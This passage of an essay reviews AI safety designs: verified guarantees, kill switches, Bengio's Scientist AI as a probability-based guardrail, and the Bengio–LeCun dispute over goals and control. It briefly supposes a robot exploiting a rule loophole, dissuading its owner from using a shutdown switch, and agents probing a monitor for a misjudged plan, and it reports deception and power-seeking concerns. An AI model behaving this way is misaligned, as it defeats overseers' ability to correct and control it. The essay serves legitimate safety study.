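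The paper grades each part of a design, which makes the remaining gap easier to see. World models range from level 0 to level 5, and a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, as LeCun's would probably be, is at level 1. Specifications range from 0 to 7, where 7 would be a complete account of everything people might want. LeCun's rule about the kitchen knife would do reasonably well, since hand-written rules for limited purposes are at level 3. Verifiers range from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee requires at least level 8. Improving guardrails by trial and error is at about level 1. LeCun would not consider that score a failing, because he doesn't think a proof is possible.

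### Does anyone have the model or the specification?

The obvious criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has written an adequate world model or specification for the machines that worried Russell and Bengio, such as one that advises millions of people or runs a company. Engineers do already write both for aircraft controllers.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit much of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to inspect. Listing everything a person might do avoids the problem for the toddler, but not for a chatbot, because a person might respond to any sentence by doing something harmful. A verifier that considered every possible reaction could therefore never approve a sentence.

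They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is partly right, but a guarantee can be too weak to be useful, and the model's estimate of its own uncertainty could also be wrong.

Another answer is that a machine can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such a machine is possible, so is an accurate enough world model. But verification needs a more accurate model than the dangerous machine does, because the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while the machine has to find only one that works.

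Finally, they answer that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to LeCun, because the engineers in his account also have to assume that the next mistake will be small enough to survive. It is also a good reason to write the assumptions down, even if nobody can prove anything from them.

The specification may be the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a rule which works in normal situations can fail once a strong planner optimises against it. Bengio made the same point about incomplete safety rules two months later. A verifier doesn't solve this problem. For example, if the rule forbids a vacuum robot to clean while anyone is asleep, the robot could plan to wake a baby and then clean, and the verifier would correctly prove that the plan follows the rule.

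Russell's assistance games could supply a different specification, that the AI must be provably beneficial to the person it works for. The paper includes this as an option but notes that the proof would then rest on assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

The verifier looks more realistic than it did in 2024, when specialists had to work hard to prove even simple properties of software. The proposal expressed the hope that AI would take over this work, and AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of some very hard theorems. But better provers don't help when nobody knows how to write the statement to be proved.

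The proposal is strongest where the rule is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a kill switch or a fixed lifetime. A proof about a chip's kill switch doesn't require a theory of human values. Carey had asked for something similar in 2017, when he wanted shutdown to depend on one small verified component. The coffee robot couldn't disable such a switch by tampering with the chip, but it might still persuade its owner not to use the switch.

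### Scientist AI

Bengio also worked on a design meant to have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out a research plan for this design, which they called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain its data, and a second component uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues distinguish Scientist AI from agents, which pursue goals, and from language models, which learn to imitate or please people.

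A predictor can still affect the world. If a widely trusted system forecasts that a candidate will win an election, some people may vote differently, and a system that earned a reward for every correct forecast would have an incentive to influence them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the real-world effects of its answers. They would also ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

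They think it could help scientists with research, help people build more powerful AI safely, and check the actions of AI agents. To check a proposed action, it would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was higher than people were willing to accept.

Suppose a cleaning robot proposes to mix two products. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to a theory that the mixture is harmless, and 10% to a theory that it has a one-in-five chance of hurting somebody. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the owner accepts a risk of at most 0.1%, the predictor blocks the plan. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated the risk as zero.

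The same method could help with ambiguous rules. A robot trying to finish cleaning benefits from reading the rule about sleeping people literally, but a predictor doesn't benefit from either reading. If it estimates a 90% chance that the owner also meant the robot not to wake the baby, it will report a 90% chance that the plan breaks the rule. This answers Bengio's worry about loopholes better than a proof does, because nobody has to write a complete specification. But the predictor must understand what people mean, and an agent that submits thousands of plans may eventually find one that the predictor misjudges.

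Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that today's systems become more prone to deception when companies train them with more computing power. Their argument depends on Scientist AI having no unintended goals, and they describe several precautions against such goals.

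An agent checked by a Scientist AI resembles LeCun's machine. In both, one component proposes actions, a world model predicts the results, and a guardrail blocks the dangerous ones. But LeCun's guardrails are part of the planner that pursues the task, while Bengio's check is a separate system that is not designed to complete the task. Bengio regarded pairing an agent with a Scientist AI as second best. He and his colleagues recommended it in case society goes ahead with very capable agents despite the risks.

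### Is an AI without goals still useful?

In February 2026, according to secondhand accounts, LeCun objected that nothing useful works without an objective. Bengio reportedly replied that he opposed only implicit goals that nobody controls.

Part of this dispute comes from using "objective" to mean both what designers train a system to maximise and a state of the world that the system tries to bring about. Scientist AI has an objective only in the first sense, because its designers train it to maximise how well it explains its data. LeCun is right about that sense, and Bengio's plan doesn't contradict him. An implicit goal is one that a system picks up in training without anybody choosing it, as when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

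Bengio and LeCun both want people to choose what a system optimises, and both distrust goals that emerge by accident from training. If Bengio objects only to implicit goals, he should also prefer LeCun's planner, whose task and guardrails engineers can read, to an agent built from a language model.

But in his 2025 paper, Bengio objects to explicit goals too. He says that even innocent-looking goals can lead agents to protect themselves and seek power, and that we still don't know how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. Those objections apply as much to goals written by engineers as to goals learned by a network. Bengio may count a written goal as uncontrolled if nobody can control what the machine does to achieve it. LeCun thinks guardrails will provide that control, so the two still disagree about the question they argued over in 2019.

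LeCun also remained confident that people would stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves. In an interview with James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compared future AI systems to research assistants and said that "we will still be their boss". He thought the relationship would be like a professor's with a PhD student.

Professors supervise students who are cleverer than they are, which is a reasonable counterexample to Hinton's claim that only babies control anyone more intelligent than they are. But the gap in intelligence is usually small, and the student needs the professor's approval to get a degree. LeCun himself mentioned another difference, that a PhD student is supposed to become independent in the end.
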